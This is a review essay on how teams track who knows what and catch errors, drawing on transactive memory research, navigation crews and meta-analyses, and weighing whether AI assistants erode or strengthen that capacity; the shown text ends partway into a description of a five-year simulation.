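# How AI assistants change what teams know about each other and how well they catch errors

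## How teams know who knows what and catch mistakes

People in teams often make mistakes, and their colleagues catch many of them before they do harm. How many they catch depends partly on whether they know who knows what, and on how much they question and check each other's work. Researchers have studied both since the 1980s, in couples, ships' crews and many kinds of workgroups. AI assistants now answer questions that people used to ask colleagues and do work that colleagues used to do, so they may make teams better or worse at catching errors.

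In an invented example, four software engineers run an online shop. Marta knows the billing system. Tom, who does not, adds a discount feature that rounds each invoice line to the nearest cent before adding the tax. The billing system rounds only once, at the end, so some invoices come out a cent or two wrong. Ines reads Tom's code before release. The early rounding looks odd to her, but she cannot tell whether it is a mistake. She knows that Marta would know, so she asks her in the team's shared channel. Marta explains what is wrong, Tom moves the rounding to the end, and Marta reruns a batch of last month's invoices to check that the totals agree. Olek, the fourth engineer, only read the exchange, but he now knows how the billing system rounds and whom to ask about it.

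The mistake could have survived in several ways. Ines could have skimmed the code. She could have felt the same unease but let it go because she had no one to ask, or she could have asked Olek, who worked on billing before the last rewrite and would have confidently given her an answer that was two years out of date. Tom could have read Marta's reply and forgotten to act on it. These failures match the steps in Sasou and Reason's 1999 work on team errors, in which people detect an error, indicate it to someone who can act, and correct it. Knowing who knows what matters most when indicating an error. Ines's doubt was of little use until it reached Marta, which happened because Ines knew what Marta knew. The same knowledge also helps somewhat with detection, since a team that knows its members' expertise can send a billing change to the billing expert for review in the first place.

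### The directory

The social psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory in 1985 to explain how couples share the work of remembering. "You just have to remember who knows it," he said later in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*. A person's directory is their set of beliefs about which partner or teammate knows what. The word comes from a comparison with computers. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) point out in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* that machines with separate memories can share them if each keeps a short, current record of what the others hold. Similarly, someone who doesn't know where the candles are can find them in a blackout by asking a partner who does.

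*A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1995) describes three jobs that keep such a system running. Members learn who knows what (directory updating), pass new information to whoever should hold it (information allocation), and work out how to get it back when they need it (retrieval coordination). In the shop, whoever receives an email about a change in sales tax forwards it to Marta. The other three can then safely forget the details, as long as Marta is around.

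People build their directories of who knows what from limited evidence. With a stranger, they rely on stereotypes about age or sex. Later, according to Wegner and his co-authors, they draw on agreements (whoever takes on the bills becomes the one who knows about money), impressions of who is better at what, and signs of access to information, such as who heard the news first, spent longest on it or dealt with it most recently. People learn much of this by talking. Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, reviewed 64 studies and concluded that these systems form through communication about expertise.

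A directory can be wrong even when everyone shares it. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* separates the accuracy of members' beliefs about each other from how far members agree on who knows what. All four engineers in the shop might agree that Olek is the person to ask about billing when that belief is out of date. Dividing up the work of remembering can also lead to lapses, and Wegner and colleagues describe cases in which each partner lets something go because they believe the other is keeping track of it.

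They also ran an experiment with 59 dating couples who had been together for at least three months. The researchers kept some couples together and paired the other people with an opposite-sex stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven fields, such as food, history and television, without talking, expecting to recall the key items together. The researchers told some pairs who should remember which fields. Without these instructions, couples recalled 31.4 items between them and strangers recalled 27.6. With instructions, couples recalled 23.8 and strangers 30.1. It seems that the couples already had a division of labor and the assigned one disrupted it. Couples agreed on who was the expert in 5.5 of the seven fields, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 for guessing.

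The couples' advantage without instructions was slight, and Wegner and colleagues call it not particularly robust. The harm from the imposed scheme was clearer. This harm is relevant when an organization changes who answers which questions, though the experiment measured recall and agreement about expertise, not whether people catch mistakes.

Researchers often summarize transactive memory as "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, think this leaves too much out. It would cover four people who all know the same things and know that they do, even though they would gain nothing from asking each other. Members must also know different things, and they must learn, store and retrieve knowledge through one another. As they do, they keep updating their understanding of who knows what. If they stop, their outdated understanding can hurt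 their performance. Lewis and Herndon cite a laboratory study in which groups that had one member replaced kept using their old arrangement and performed worse as a result, until coaches got them to pause and think about who now knew what.

Few workplaces let a researcher watch a directory directly, so studies mostly look for three signs that a transactive memory system is at work. Lewis built a questionnaire around them in 2003, drawing on an earlier laboratory study of groups that assembled electronics:

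- Specialization: members know different things. Marta knows billing, and the others do not.
- Credibility: members rely on what the others know. Tom changes his code on Marta's word.
- Coordination: members put their knowledge together smoothly. The question, the answer and the fix follow without confusion about who does what.

These are signs of a transactive memory system, not parts of it, and Lewis and Herndon warn against reading any one of them alone. A team with a good project manager could score very high on coordination even if everyone in it knew the same things. A rise in coordination scores after a team adopts an AI tool would therefore not show, by itself, that members know better who knows what. Even with all the signs together, it is hard to measure whether a group's memory amounts to more than its members' memories added up, a problem that *Transactive memory in small, intimate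 groups* (2018) raises about Wegner's theory.

A shared mental model is the understanding of task, roles and situation that team members hold in common. According to *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), a shared mental model is good to the degree that members' knowledge is alike and accurate, whereas in a transactive memory system members divide the knowledge and get it from one another. Both are associated with better team performance. The four engineers' shared mental model includes the rule that nothing goes out until a second person has read it, which they all know. Only Marta knows the rounding rule, but the other three know that she does, and this is part of their transactive memory. Ines probably needed both. The early rounding seemed odd to her because she had a general sense of how the shop's code should look, and she knew from her directory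 whom to ask about it.

### Seeing and overhearing on a ship's bridge

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins traces his work on how people notice mistakes to a day in November 1980. He had boarded a U.S. Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam plant, but spent most of that day on the navigation bridge as the ship came in from the North Pacific to Puget Sound.

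One person can usually navigate a ship on the open sea, but near a port, where the ship has little room to maneuver, a team does it. Observers read the bearings of landmarks off a scale in a telescopic sight, and a plotter draws the bearings as lines on a chart. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always draws three, which cross to form a small triangle. If one of the bearings is wrong, the triangle is larger, so the plotter can spot other people's errors in the course of ordinary work.

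For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched such teams during real operations on several ships. The teams made a surprising number of errors but caught virtually all of them before they left the team. Seifert and Hutchins argue that to catch an error, a person needs access to it, enough knowledge to expect something different, spare attention, and a perspective from which the error looks odd.

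Team members had access to each other's work because they worked within sight and earshot. Many of the errors were caught by people who were simply following what those around them did and who felt responsible for any part of the job they could help with. Hutchins calls what each member can see and hear of the others' work the horizon of observation. Niler and colleagues similarly argue that frequent contact lets teams that share a room find misunderstandings that would last longer at a distance.

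Team members gained this knowledge by moving up the career ladder. Novices start by taking bearings and later plot the bearings that others take, so whoever receives a bad bearing has probably produced one in the past. Hutchins held in a 1990 chapter that this overlap makes the team "very robust in the face of individual component failure", according to AcaWiki's summary, *The technology of team navigation*.

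A heavy workload may make people err more and leave them less time and attention to watch each other. Some ships therefore keep one qualified navigator, the evaluator, out of the calculations so that he or she can focus solely on monitoring. The team may then make more errors because fewer people are doing the calculations, but also catch more of them.

Team members missed some errors because they thought about bearings differently. To the observer at the sight, a bearing may be just three digits, while the plotter has to treat it as a direction. Observers often passed on readings they would have recognized as wrong if they had thought about the direction the digits represented.

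Seifert and Hutchins place diagnosis between detecting an error and correcting it, and one of their cases shows what diagnosis requires. At noon, with his ship due west of the harbor entrance, a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back in harbor at 16:00. He marked the point four hours' sailing from the harbor. An experienced quartermaster looking on objected that a ship that sailed on to that point would not be back in time. If the harbor were one hour away, the ship would need three hours to reach the mark and four to return, and would arrive at 19:00. The right method is to subtract the one hour home from the four available and sail west for half of the remaining three, which leaves two and a half hours for the return. Someone who knows the task can see which step the novice skipped and explain it. Other corrections on the bridge were much poorer, and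 a busy crew member sometimes had time only to complain or to tell the other to do better. When a correction did explain the mistake, everyone within earshot could learn from it, as Olek did from Marta's.

This evidence comes from observation aboard a handful of ships, some of it recorded on audio and video tape, and it does not show how many errors the same crews would have caught if they could not hear one another. It covers errors and their correction but does not measure what crew members believed about each other's knowledge. On a bridge where seniors have held the junior jobs, the crew may have had little need to keep track of who knew what.

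That points to a tension between the two lines of research. A transactive memory system is useful because members know different things, but the navigators caught errors because they knew many of the same things. In the shop, if Marta makes a billing mistake, anyone who doubts the bill and follows an accurate directory will take the question back to Marta. Somebody else has to know enough about billing to press the point. Specialization makes a team more knowledgeable but leaves fewer people able to check any given piece of work. How much overlap is worthwhile will depend on the task and on how serious an error would be.

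Overlap does not catch every error either. *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* describes teams as having a wider range of cues, expertise and perspectives than any one person, but also failings of their own. *Collective Failure*, a chapter on errors in teams, distinguishes errors that begin with one member from errors that begin with the group, because the two spread differently. If all four engineers wrongly believe that delivery charges are tax-free, they will not catch the mistake by overhearing each other.

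### What a second checker adds

Redundancy means having more than one person or system check the same thing. In the simplest case, one checker's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether another has found it. If each checker finds 70% of errors, the first misses 30% and the second misses 30% of those, which leaves 9%, so the pair finds 91%. A third checker brings the total to 97.3%.

Checkers often have the same training and find the same things hard, and then they tend to miss the same errors. Let q be the share of errors that each of two checkers misses, and r the correlation between their misses: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

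q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term is the probability that both checkers miss an error if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which equals the correlation r times the variance of a single checker's misses, q(1 − q). With q = 0.3 and r = 0.5, both checkers miss 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195 of the errors, so the pair finds 80.5%. The second checker adds 10.5 percentage points to the first one's 70%, where an independent checker would have added 21. In general, the second checker adds (1 − r)·q(1 − q), which is zero when r = 1, even though that checker would have found 70% of the errors working alone.

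The correlation can also fall below zero, which is better than independence. People who look at the work from different angles, like the bearing observer and the plotter, may miss different errors. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.43, at which they never miss the same error and so together catch them all.

The formula ignores false alarms. If each checker also independently flags 10% of sound work, the pair flags 19% of it, and someone has to look into every case. The formula also treats q as fixed, although people who share a check may each put in less effort (social loafing) or rely on an automated aid instead of searching themselves (automation bias). If sharing the job raised each person's miss rate from 30% to 50%, two independent checkers would find 75% of errors between them, only slightly more than the 70% one person would find alone.

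This calculation also covers only detection. Suppose the pair finds 91% of errors but reports only 80% of those to someone who can fix them, because the checkers often don't know whom to tell. The team then corrects about 73% of all errors. A single checker who found 70% and always knew whom to tell would get all of those corrected, so not knowing whom to tell cancels nearly all the benefit of adding a second checker.

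### Assistants, teammates and the open question

Ships' crews worked with automation long before chatbots existed. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* traces the events that led to the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. It argues that automation doesn't just replace human work with machine work, but also changes the task, creates new ways for things to go wrong, and delays the point at which people can notice an error and recover from it. One accident is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often.

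People's mental directories of who knows what can also include machines. Harvard Magazine describes a study by Wegner and others in which people with access to search engines remembered fewer facts because they knew they could look them up. Wegner took this to mean that the internet had become part of people's transactive memory.

The same AI model could serve a team as an assistant or as a teammate. Team members consult an AI assistant or delegate work to it, individually or as a group. For example, Tom asks it how to round an invoice and reads the answer on his own screen. An AI teammate fills a role in the team and takes part in its communication. It might review every change before release and post possible problems in the channel, where all four engineers can read them.

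The distinction matters because it affects who sees the exchange. If Tom asks an assistant in private, Marta does not find out that he is working on invoices, and Olek does not find out that Marta is the one who knows about them. But the assistant may spot the rounding mistake before Ines opens the code, and it is available at midnight when Marta is asleep. Everyone on the team can see an AI teammate's remarks, but the engineers then need an accurate idea of which topics it handles well and where it tends to go wrong, just as they do for Olek.

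It is an open question whether AI assistants weaken, preserve or improve a team's knowledge of who knows what and its ability to catch errors. A team could lose track of its members' expertise and still catch more errors than before if the assistant were a good enough checker. Few studies measure both effects. The question matters most when the AI itself makes the errors, because people who rely on it every day must remain able, for years, to notice, judge and correct them. This lasting ability, a group's oversight capacity, may depend on the same habits of asking and overhearing colleagues that the assistant makes less necessary.

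## What studies of all-human teams show

Most research on transactive memory has looked at teams with no AI in them. It offers fairly good evidence that people work better together when they know each other's strengths. There is much less evidence about catching errors, because researchers have usually measured how well a team performed, not how many of its own mistakes it found.

### The radio experiments

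Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught people to assemble a transistor radio, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, those who had trained in a group worked with the same group again, while those who had trained alone joined new groups of three. Each group had to recall the procedure and then build a radio.

The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built radios with fewer assembly errors. To find out why, the researchers filmed the groups, and judges rated the tapes for specialization, coordination and credibility, the three signs of a transactive memory system that Lewis later built into a questionnaire. If training together helps by creating such a system, then two groups that show the signs equally strongly should make about the same number of errors, however they trained. Liang and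 colleagues found that this was mostly true, and that social factors explained little of the benefit of training together.

The ratings in this analysis may partly reflect success instead of explaining it, because a group that is assembling its radio correctly will tend to look well coordinated, and its members have little reason to doubt each other. The groups that trained together also had practice talking to each other, which might have helped even if they had learned nothing about who was good at what.

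In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky tested whether group training helps mainly by improving communication. They trained some people together and others apart, and gave some of those trained apart written information about each other's skills, so that they knew who was good at what without having talked during training. If better communication were the main benefit of group training, this information should have helped little. But the groups that received it did about as well as the groups that had trained together, and both did better than groups whose members had trained apart without it. This is the clearest evidence that knowing who knows what helps in itself.

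An earlier follow-up by Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1996) supports the same conclusion. They trained some people in one group and then moved them to another before the test. These people did no better than those who had trained alone, so training together helped because people got to know their particular teammates, not because they practised working in a group.

The written sheets also suggest that written information could replace some of what team members learn about each other by talking. A company that worries about its engineers talking less could keep a good list of who knows what. But the sheets were accurate and up to date, and they covered only three people and one small task. Somebody would have to maintain the company's list. Otherwise, the online shop's list would still name Olek as the billing expert two years after the rewrite.

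Lewis, Lange and Gillis (2005), in *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer*, asked whether a transactive memory system helps a group on tasks other than the one on which it developed the system. Groups that already had such a system and had worked on two tasks of the same kind were more likely to understand the principles behind those tasks. After only one task, there was no strong evidence that the system helped with the next. How much learning carried over also depended on whether members kept their specialties between tasks, especially if they had developed their earlier system with a different group.

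Understanding the principles could help people catch errors, as it helped the quartermaster who corrected the noon calculation. However, Lewis, Lange and Gillis measured learning and did not test whether anyone in the groups became better at noticing mistakes.

### Accurate and inaccurate directories at work

The radio groups worked together only briefly, but Austin (2003), in *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, studied established groups in a large apparel and sporting goods company. The study's measure of transactive memory combined how much members knew, how specialized they were, how much they agreed on who knew what, and how accurate those beliefs were. Researchers rarely measure accuracy in the field. Many studies instead use Lewis's questionnaire, which asks members for their impressions of how the team works.

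Groups with higher combined scores did better against their goals and received better evaluations from outsiders and their own members. This held for knowledge of the task and for knowledge about relationships outside the group. But because the score combines four ingredients, a group of very knowledgeable people could outscore a group of novices even if its members had a poorer idea of who knew what. Austin observed existing groups rather than assigning them to conditions, so some may have developed good transactive memory because they were doing well and people stayed.

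Pearsall, Ellis and Bell (2008), in *Slippage in the System*, looked directly at what happens when the directory goes wrong. They put 276 students into 69 teams of four, which defended a region against intruders in a computer simulation. Each member had different vehicles and knew different things about the intruders. The researchers then examined three kinds of mistake in how members used their knowledge of each other:

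- Members misstated their own expertise. Teams in which this happened more often performed worse (a correlation of −0.37), and their members had a less accurate picture of each other's roles (−0.43).
- Members gave information to a teammate who lacked the expertise to use it. This had almost no relationship with performance (−0.05).
- Members asked the wrong person for information. This happened too rarely to analyze.

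A false claim of expertise can change where everyone sends their questions from then on, whereas a misdirected message may do little harm because the recipient can see that it is meant for someone else. Pearsall and colleagues conclude that team members do too little to challenge claims of expertise outside their own field, which means the teams were poor at catching errors in their directory of who knows what. The correlation does not prove that the false claims caused the poor performance, since a member who was confused about the game might both misdescribe their role and play badly.

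This is a hard problem for a team of specialists. If Olek says he still knows the billing system, only Marta can easily tell he is wrong, and she may not be in the conversation.

### How strong the link to performance is

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies covering 3,738 groups, including studies of both transactive memory and shared mental models. The average correlation between transactive memory and performance was 0.44 after they corrected for unreliable measurement. If both follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for transactive memory would have nearly a 65% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that the true correlation varies by setting and lies between 0.25 and 0.63 in 80% of settings.

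Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) updated the analysis with newer work in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, bringing the total to 128 studies. The average correlation between transactive memory and performance fell to 0.29, with a range of 0.07 to 0.51, which lowers the 65% chance to about 59%. Since the update built on the old database, the newer results must have been considerably weaker.

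Over the same period, the correlation between shared mental models and performance rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's more specialized and scattered teams depend more on a shared understanding of their task. Early studies of transactive memory may also have overstated its effect, as often happens in a young field. If modern teams do depend more on shared understanding, that strengthens the case for overlapping knowledge, which the example of the navigation crews also supports.

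*Transactive memory systems in context* (Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) examined 76 studies to find out why the link varies. The link was stronger in national cultures where people accept larger differences in power and feel more loyalty to their own group. Teams whose members differed more in the information they brought tended to have weaker transactive memory systems, even though these teams have the most to gain from knowing who knows what.

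The size of the link also depends on how researchers measure the transactive memory system and the results it is supposed to improve. Fausett (2024), in *The Influence of Task Process and Task Structure on Transactive Memory Systems*, found an average correlation of 0.44 with team outcomes of all kinds, but the correlation differed greatly between self-reported and observer-rated outcomes.

| Meta-analysis | What the studies measured | Pooled correlation |
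|---|---|---|
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Transactive memory as a whole, with performance | 0.47 |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Specialization only, with performance | 0.35 |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Transactive memory, with subjective ratings of performance | 0.50 |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Transactive memory, with objective performance | 0.42 |
| Fausett | Transactive memory, with self-reported outcomes | 0.65 |
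| Fausett | Transactive memory, with outcomes rated by observers | 0.34 |

The gap in Fausett's figures probably arises at least partly because the same people fill in questionnaires on how well their team coordinates and how well it is doing, and those who are happy with the team are likely to give high marks on both. Zhou and Pazos (2020), in *Empirical Perspectives of Transactive Memory Systems*, likewise found that transactive memory systems were more strongly linked to how members feel about their team than to how it performs. They found no sign that the choice of measure for the transactive memory system made a difference, which fits poorly with the 0.47 and 0.35 in the table. *Measurement Matters* (2026), in press at *Small Group Research*, is a meta-analysis on the same topic.

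How a study measures results seems to affect the correlation more than how it measures transactive memory. For performance that someone outside the team can judge, a moderate correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 is a reasonable reading of these analyses. Most of the underlying studies are correlational, so the reason to think some of the link is causal comes from the radio experiments.

### Good work and caught errors

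A team can produce better work without catching more errors. The radio experiments counted the errors left at the end, so a group that made four errors and caught none would get the same score as a group that made twelve and caught eight. When people know each other's strengths, each can do the part they are best at, and the group will make fewer errors. That alone could explain the better radios, even if nobody checked anybody else's work.

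The pooled studies don't show how well teams catch errors either, since their measures of performance include simulation scores, the number of targets destroyed and supervisors' ratings. They also measure something closer to checking, called behavioral process, which covers what members do together to get the work done, such as planning, coordinating and monitoring. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a correlation of 0.62 between transactive memory and behavioral process. The 2017 update found a correlation of 0.44, with a range from 0.02 to 0.86, so there may be almost no link in some settings.

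The 2010 analysis also separates planning from activity during the work, which includes monitoring and coordination. Transactive memory and shared mental models, taken together, had a correlation of 0.43 with planning and 0.29 with activity during the work. The first figure is based on four correlations and the second on ten, so the difference may not mean much. Monitoring also includes tracking progress toward a goal, which is quite different from noticing a colleague's error, such as an invoice rounded too early.

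Counting the errors that a team catches is hard, and the best-known demonstration comes from hospitals. In a 1996 paper, Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, examined medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Surprisingly, units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching and of their relationships with colleagues had higher rates of detected errors.

Edmondson's explanation was that people in these units were more willing to talk about mistakes. An observer who did not know the error rates visited the units and found differences in openness that fitted this explanation. Staff in some units felt able to bring up errors, while staff in others feared blame and kept quiet. The error rates included only errors that came to light, and nobody knew how many had actually occurred.

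Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and 20 come to light, while another makes 50 and 30 come to light. The second unit looks worse, although it makes half as many errors and finds 60% of them instead of 20%. Edmondson's study covered only eight units and does not establish that the open ones were safer in this way. But it does show that a count of reported errors is not enough to tell a careful team from a careless one. If reported errors fall after a company gives its staff an AI assistant, the staff may be making fewer mistakes, noticing fewer or mentioning fewer. Finding out which requires planting errors in advance or having an independent person recheck the work.

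Edmondson measured openness and leadership but, like Seifert and Hutchins in their study of ships, did not measure team members' knowledge of who knows what. Studies of transactive memory by Liang and colleagues, Austin, and Pearsall and colleagues all measured some form of knowledge about teammates, but none counted how many errors people made and what share their teammates caught.

### What a team risks by relying on its experts

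Once everyone in the shop knows that Marta is the billing expert, the others have less reason to learn about billing. Lewis and Herndon describe this as one benefit of a transactive memory system. Members who rely on each other can learn more about their own fields, and over time their knowledge overlaps less. But this also leaves fewer people who can check Marta's work or cover for her when she is ill.

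A team that depends on an expert also needs that expert to speak up. Lewis and Herndon cite a laboratory study in which teams had stronger transactive memory systems when their most critical member was more assertive. They also cite Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak, who argue that experts with conflicting goals may keep useful knowledge to themselves. In that case, Ines would still know from an accurate directory to ask Marta, but Marta might not give her a useful answer.

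When a member leaves, the team can lose knowledge that nobody else has. In the turnover experiment that Lewis and Herndon describe, the groups that kept to their old arrangement did poorly because they made mistakes in passing on and looking for information, not because of gaps in what they knew about each other. After a coached pause, these groups did better than groups that had kept all their members.

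That is encouraging, since a short pause disrupts work very little. Everyone notices when a colleague leaves, so a manager can schedule the pause for that week. But a directory can also go out of date while the team stays the same, as it did with Olek, and then no event prompts the others to reconsider whom they should ask.

Skilton and Dooley, whom Lewis and Herndon also cite, argue that people who collaborate repeatedly on creative tasks exchange less information and settle too quickly on poor solutions. Majchrzak and colleagues, by contrast, described improvised emergency groups that coordinated well although their membership kept changing and they lacked the usual features of a transactive memory system. So teams can manage without a settled understanding of who knows what, at least for a while and when the need is obvious to everyone.

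In all-human teams, an accurate directory plausibly helps people catch errors, but nobody has measured this effect well. The radio experiments make it likely that a good directory leads to better work, and someone with a doubt needs to know whom to ask. The correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 is with performance, and the correlation with caught errors could well be lower, because a directory does little for someone who never has a doubt. For mistakes that experts make in their own field, it could even be negative, since the engineers who trust Marta most on billing are probably the least likely to check her work.

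## Theory and simulations of what an AI assistant changes

Team members build a directory of who knows what largely by asking each other questions, and an AI assistant can answer many of those questions instead. Some theorists expect this to weaken the directory over time. Others expect the assistant to maintain it better than people have. Both sides rely mostly on argument and simulation, so their predictions need to be tested in real teams.

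### How a directory could wear down

Suppose the online shop gives its engineers an assistant, and Ines asks it about Tom's early rounding instead of asking Marta. The assistant explains the mistake correctly, Tom fixes it, and customers get the right invoices. Marta isn't interrupted, but she also doesn't learn that Tom is working on invoices, and Ines isn't reminded of what Marta knows.

*When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) takes from Wegner's theory the idea that a team keeps track of who knows what through repeated exchanges between people. When an engineer gets the right answer from an assistant instead, no one learns anything new about who knows what. One missed conversation does no harm, but the worry is that after hundreds of them, the team's awareness of who knows what will be out of date.

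Meanwhile, Marta spends a year on the warehouse system, and a new engineer, Priya, takes over billing. If the others still asked around, they would learn this when Marta first referred one of them to Priya. If they take their billing questions to the assistant, they may go on thinking of Marta as the expert, and newcomers may not have anyone in mind at all. Nobody notices until the assistant cannot solve a problem, such as a tax office rejecting invoices over a rule it has announced only by phone. Ines then asks the wrong person or decides that the problem probably doesn't matter.

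Every step of this story could go differently. Ines might never have asked Marta such a small question, in which case the assistant wouldn't be replacing a conversation. In Annunziata et al.'s survey, AI use was associated with more consultation of colleagues. People also learn about each other from meetings and from reading each other's code, and Moreland and Myaskovsky's radio groups did well with written sheets. An old directory is still correct if nobody has changed jobs. Even when it is wrong, Marta can send Ines on to Priya, which takes a few minutes. The danger is someone like Olek, who confidently gives an outdated answer.

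The argument is therefore most convincing for teams whose work changes quickly and whose members have few other chances to see what the others do. An older simulation by Ren and colleagues supports the point about change. In it, transactive memory systems were more valuable when problems changed and knowledge became obsolete than when problems were stable (reported in Argote and Ren, 2012).

Team members may also add the assistant to their directory of who knows what. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a framework in which people include an AI system in their transactive memory once it has shown enough mastery of a task, especially a complex task that needs a lot of knowledge. The engineers might then go to the assistant with billing questions and stop keeping track of which colleague understands billing.

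They might also trust the assistant less than they trust each other. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 knowledge workers who used AI regularly and often consulted it before asking people. These workers saw the AI as knowledgeable but felt they had to verify facts it gave them. They felt less need to verify what colleagues told them, and one said of a supervisor that "if he says it like that, then it must be that way". People who doubt an assistant's answer may therefore catch errors they would miss if an expert made them. If they take their doubts to a colleague, they also refresh the directory.

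Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of a similar loss in a whole community. In their model, people who put effort into learning find out something about their own situation and also add a little to what everybody knows, as Ines did when her question to Marta taught Olek how the billing system rounds. People ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. An AI system that gives good advice about each person's situation makes the effort less worthwhile, so people make less of it and general knowledge declines. Effort is less useful when there is less general knowledge, so the decline discourages effort further. If people cut back readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge can collapse.

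According to MIT's summary of the model, AI can do more good than harm when it is moderately accurate, but its net effect is harmful when it is very accurate. If the same holds for teams, more accurate assistants would make the erosion worse. But four engineers can notice that nobody talks about billing any more and agree to review it every week, which a community of millions can't easily do. The model therefore probably overstates the danger for a small team that pays attention to the problem.

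An assistant's knowledge can also go out of date. According to a University of Passau summary, Gerlach and Lange's study *Fading Memories* describes companies that hand a task such as quality control to a machine learning system. Employees then use their expertise less, and they forget it or leave, while new hires acquire less of it. When conditions change and the system's training data no longer fits, the company has to repair the system after losing much of its expertise.

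### The assistant as a directory

In the more hopeful account, the assistant helps keep the team's directory of who knows what. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a research agenda called Collective Human-Machine Intelligence (COHUMAIN), which would study people and AI as one system whose members coordinate their memory, attention and reasoning.

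For memory, they suggest that an AI teammate could help people learn faster who knows what and help send tasks and information to the right person. It could also connect someone who needs a skill with someone who can teach it, and help the remaining members redistribute specialties when someone leaves. An AI teammate could prompt the kind of pause that helped groups in the turnover experiment at any time, even when nobody has left, such as when Marta moves to the warehouse system.

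Attention matters too, because a busy expert is little help. Gupta and colleagues point out that tracking all their coworkers' workloads and plans would overwhelm people, and that an AI teammate could make this information available. Ines could then learn that Priya knows billing and has time this afternoon.

An assistant could even give the team more of the overlapping knowledge that helped the navigation crews. Tom can ask it basic questions about billing that he would be embarrassed to ask Marta, and learn enough to notice when an invoice looks odd. If the assistant answers the routine questions, Marta has more time to discuss the hard ones. These benefits depend on Tom reading the explanations instead of just copying the code, and on Marta spending the time she saves with colleagues.

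*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a way for assistants to share what they learn from their users. Sundaresan argues that directories fail because they rely on people to update them, and people stop when they are busy. An AI memory can instead record decisions and the reasons for them as people work. Under the protocol, each employee keeps such a memory and controls what it shares, while a central server holds only the information needed to route questions.

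In Sundaresan's example, Alice has a problem with authentication, the part of a system that checks who a user is. Her assistant queries Bob's memory, finds the reasoning he recorded three months ago when he solved the same problem, and gives it to her with his name attached, without Alice and Bob ever talking. A prototype shows that the protocol can work, but Sundaresan leaves measuring its benefits to future work.

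Naming Bob as the source of the answer partly addresses the worry about erosion, because Alice learns that he knows about authentication. But Bob wasn't part of the exchange, so he may not learn that Alice is working on it, and then he can't warn her that his solution caused trouble last week. In the shop, the same system might give Ines notes on billing from before the rewrite that are correctly attributed to Olek but wrong.

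Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that gives another reason for caution. In that work, a digital dashboard of members' knowledge and specialties made teams perform worse when they were small enough to keep track without it. The shop, with its handful of engineers, may be that small. The finding doesn't cover an organization of 5,000 people, where nobody can know what everyone else knows.

The assistants described to Meske and colleagues were also poor directories of who knows what. They learned something about a user's expertise during a conversation but lost it when the user started a new one, and they never initiated contact with anyone. Persistent AI memory, which Hivemind relies on, could fix the forgetting. In *Teamwork makes the dream work*, Rubin (2025) still treats it as an open question whether people and AI can develop a transactive memory system together.

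### What would tell the two accounts apart

If colleagues ask each other fewer questions, they might be losing touch, or the assistant might be answering the trivial questions and sending the rest straight to the right person. Counting messages is therefore not enough to tell which account is right.

If the erosion account is right, members' beliefs about each other should become less accurate over months, mostly in fields where the assistant gives good answers. The damage should be hard to see until people change roles or the assistant can't solve a problem. Questions should then go to the wrong person or to nobody. If the assistant works as a directory, newcomers should find the right expert sooner, and people should consult colleagues outside their specialty more often. The benefit should be largest in big organizations and last through a reorganization, because the assistant's records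 change along with the roles.

In a good experiment, researchers would randomly assign the assistant to some teams, have members swap responsibilities a few months later, and then plant a problem that the assistant cannot solve. They would ask everyone beforehand who knows what, and then track who the members take the problem to.

Such a test might support both accounts. Ines may no longer know who understands billing but still reach Priya in a minute because the assistant gives her the name. The team would then have a good directory that its members have not memorized. That would serve them well on most days, but less well when the assistant is down or its records are wrong.

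### Five simulated years

The best-known simulation of these effects grew out of models without AI. One of these, *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems* (Anderson and Lewis, 2005), uses system dynamics, a method that treats quantities as stocks that fill and drain over time. In the model, individuals and groups learn by doing, and a group loses knowledge when people leave. Anderson and Lewis concluded that developing a transactive memory system may push people to specialize so much that productivity later suffers.

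*A Dynamic Model of Individual and Collective Learning Amid Disruption* (Anderson and Lewis, 2014) simulates events such as turnover, reorganization and new technology. In the simulations, disrupting collective learning harmed the organization in both the short and the long run, whereas disrupting individual learning could help it in the long run. If that is right, a tool that speeds up individual learning at the expense of collective learning may do an organization more harm than good.

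Figge, Anderson and Lewis added AI in *AI-Human Learning Systems*, which appeared online in 2025. Their model follows three kinds of knowledge over five years:

- Individual knowledge: what people know about their own jobs.
- Collective knowledge: what they understand together about the joint task and each other's part in it.
- AI knowledge: what the AI system contributes.

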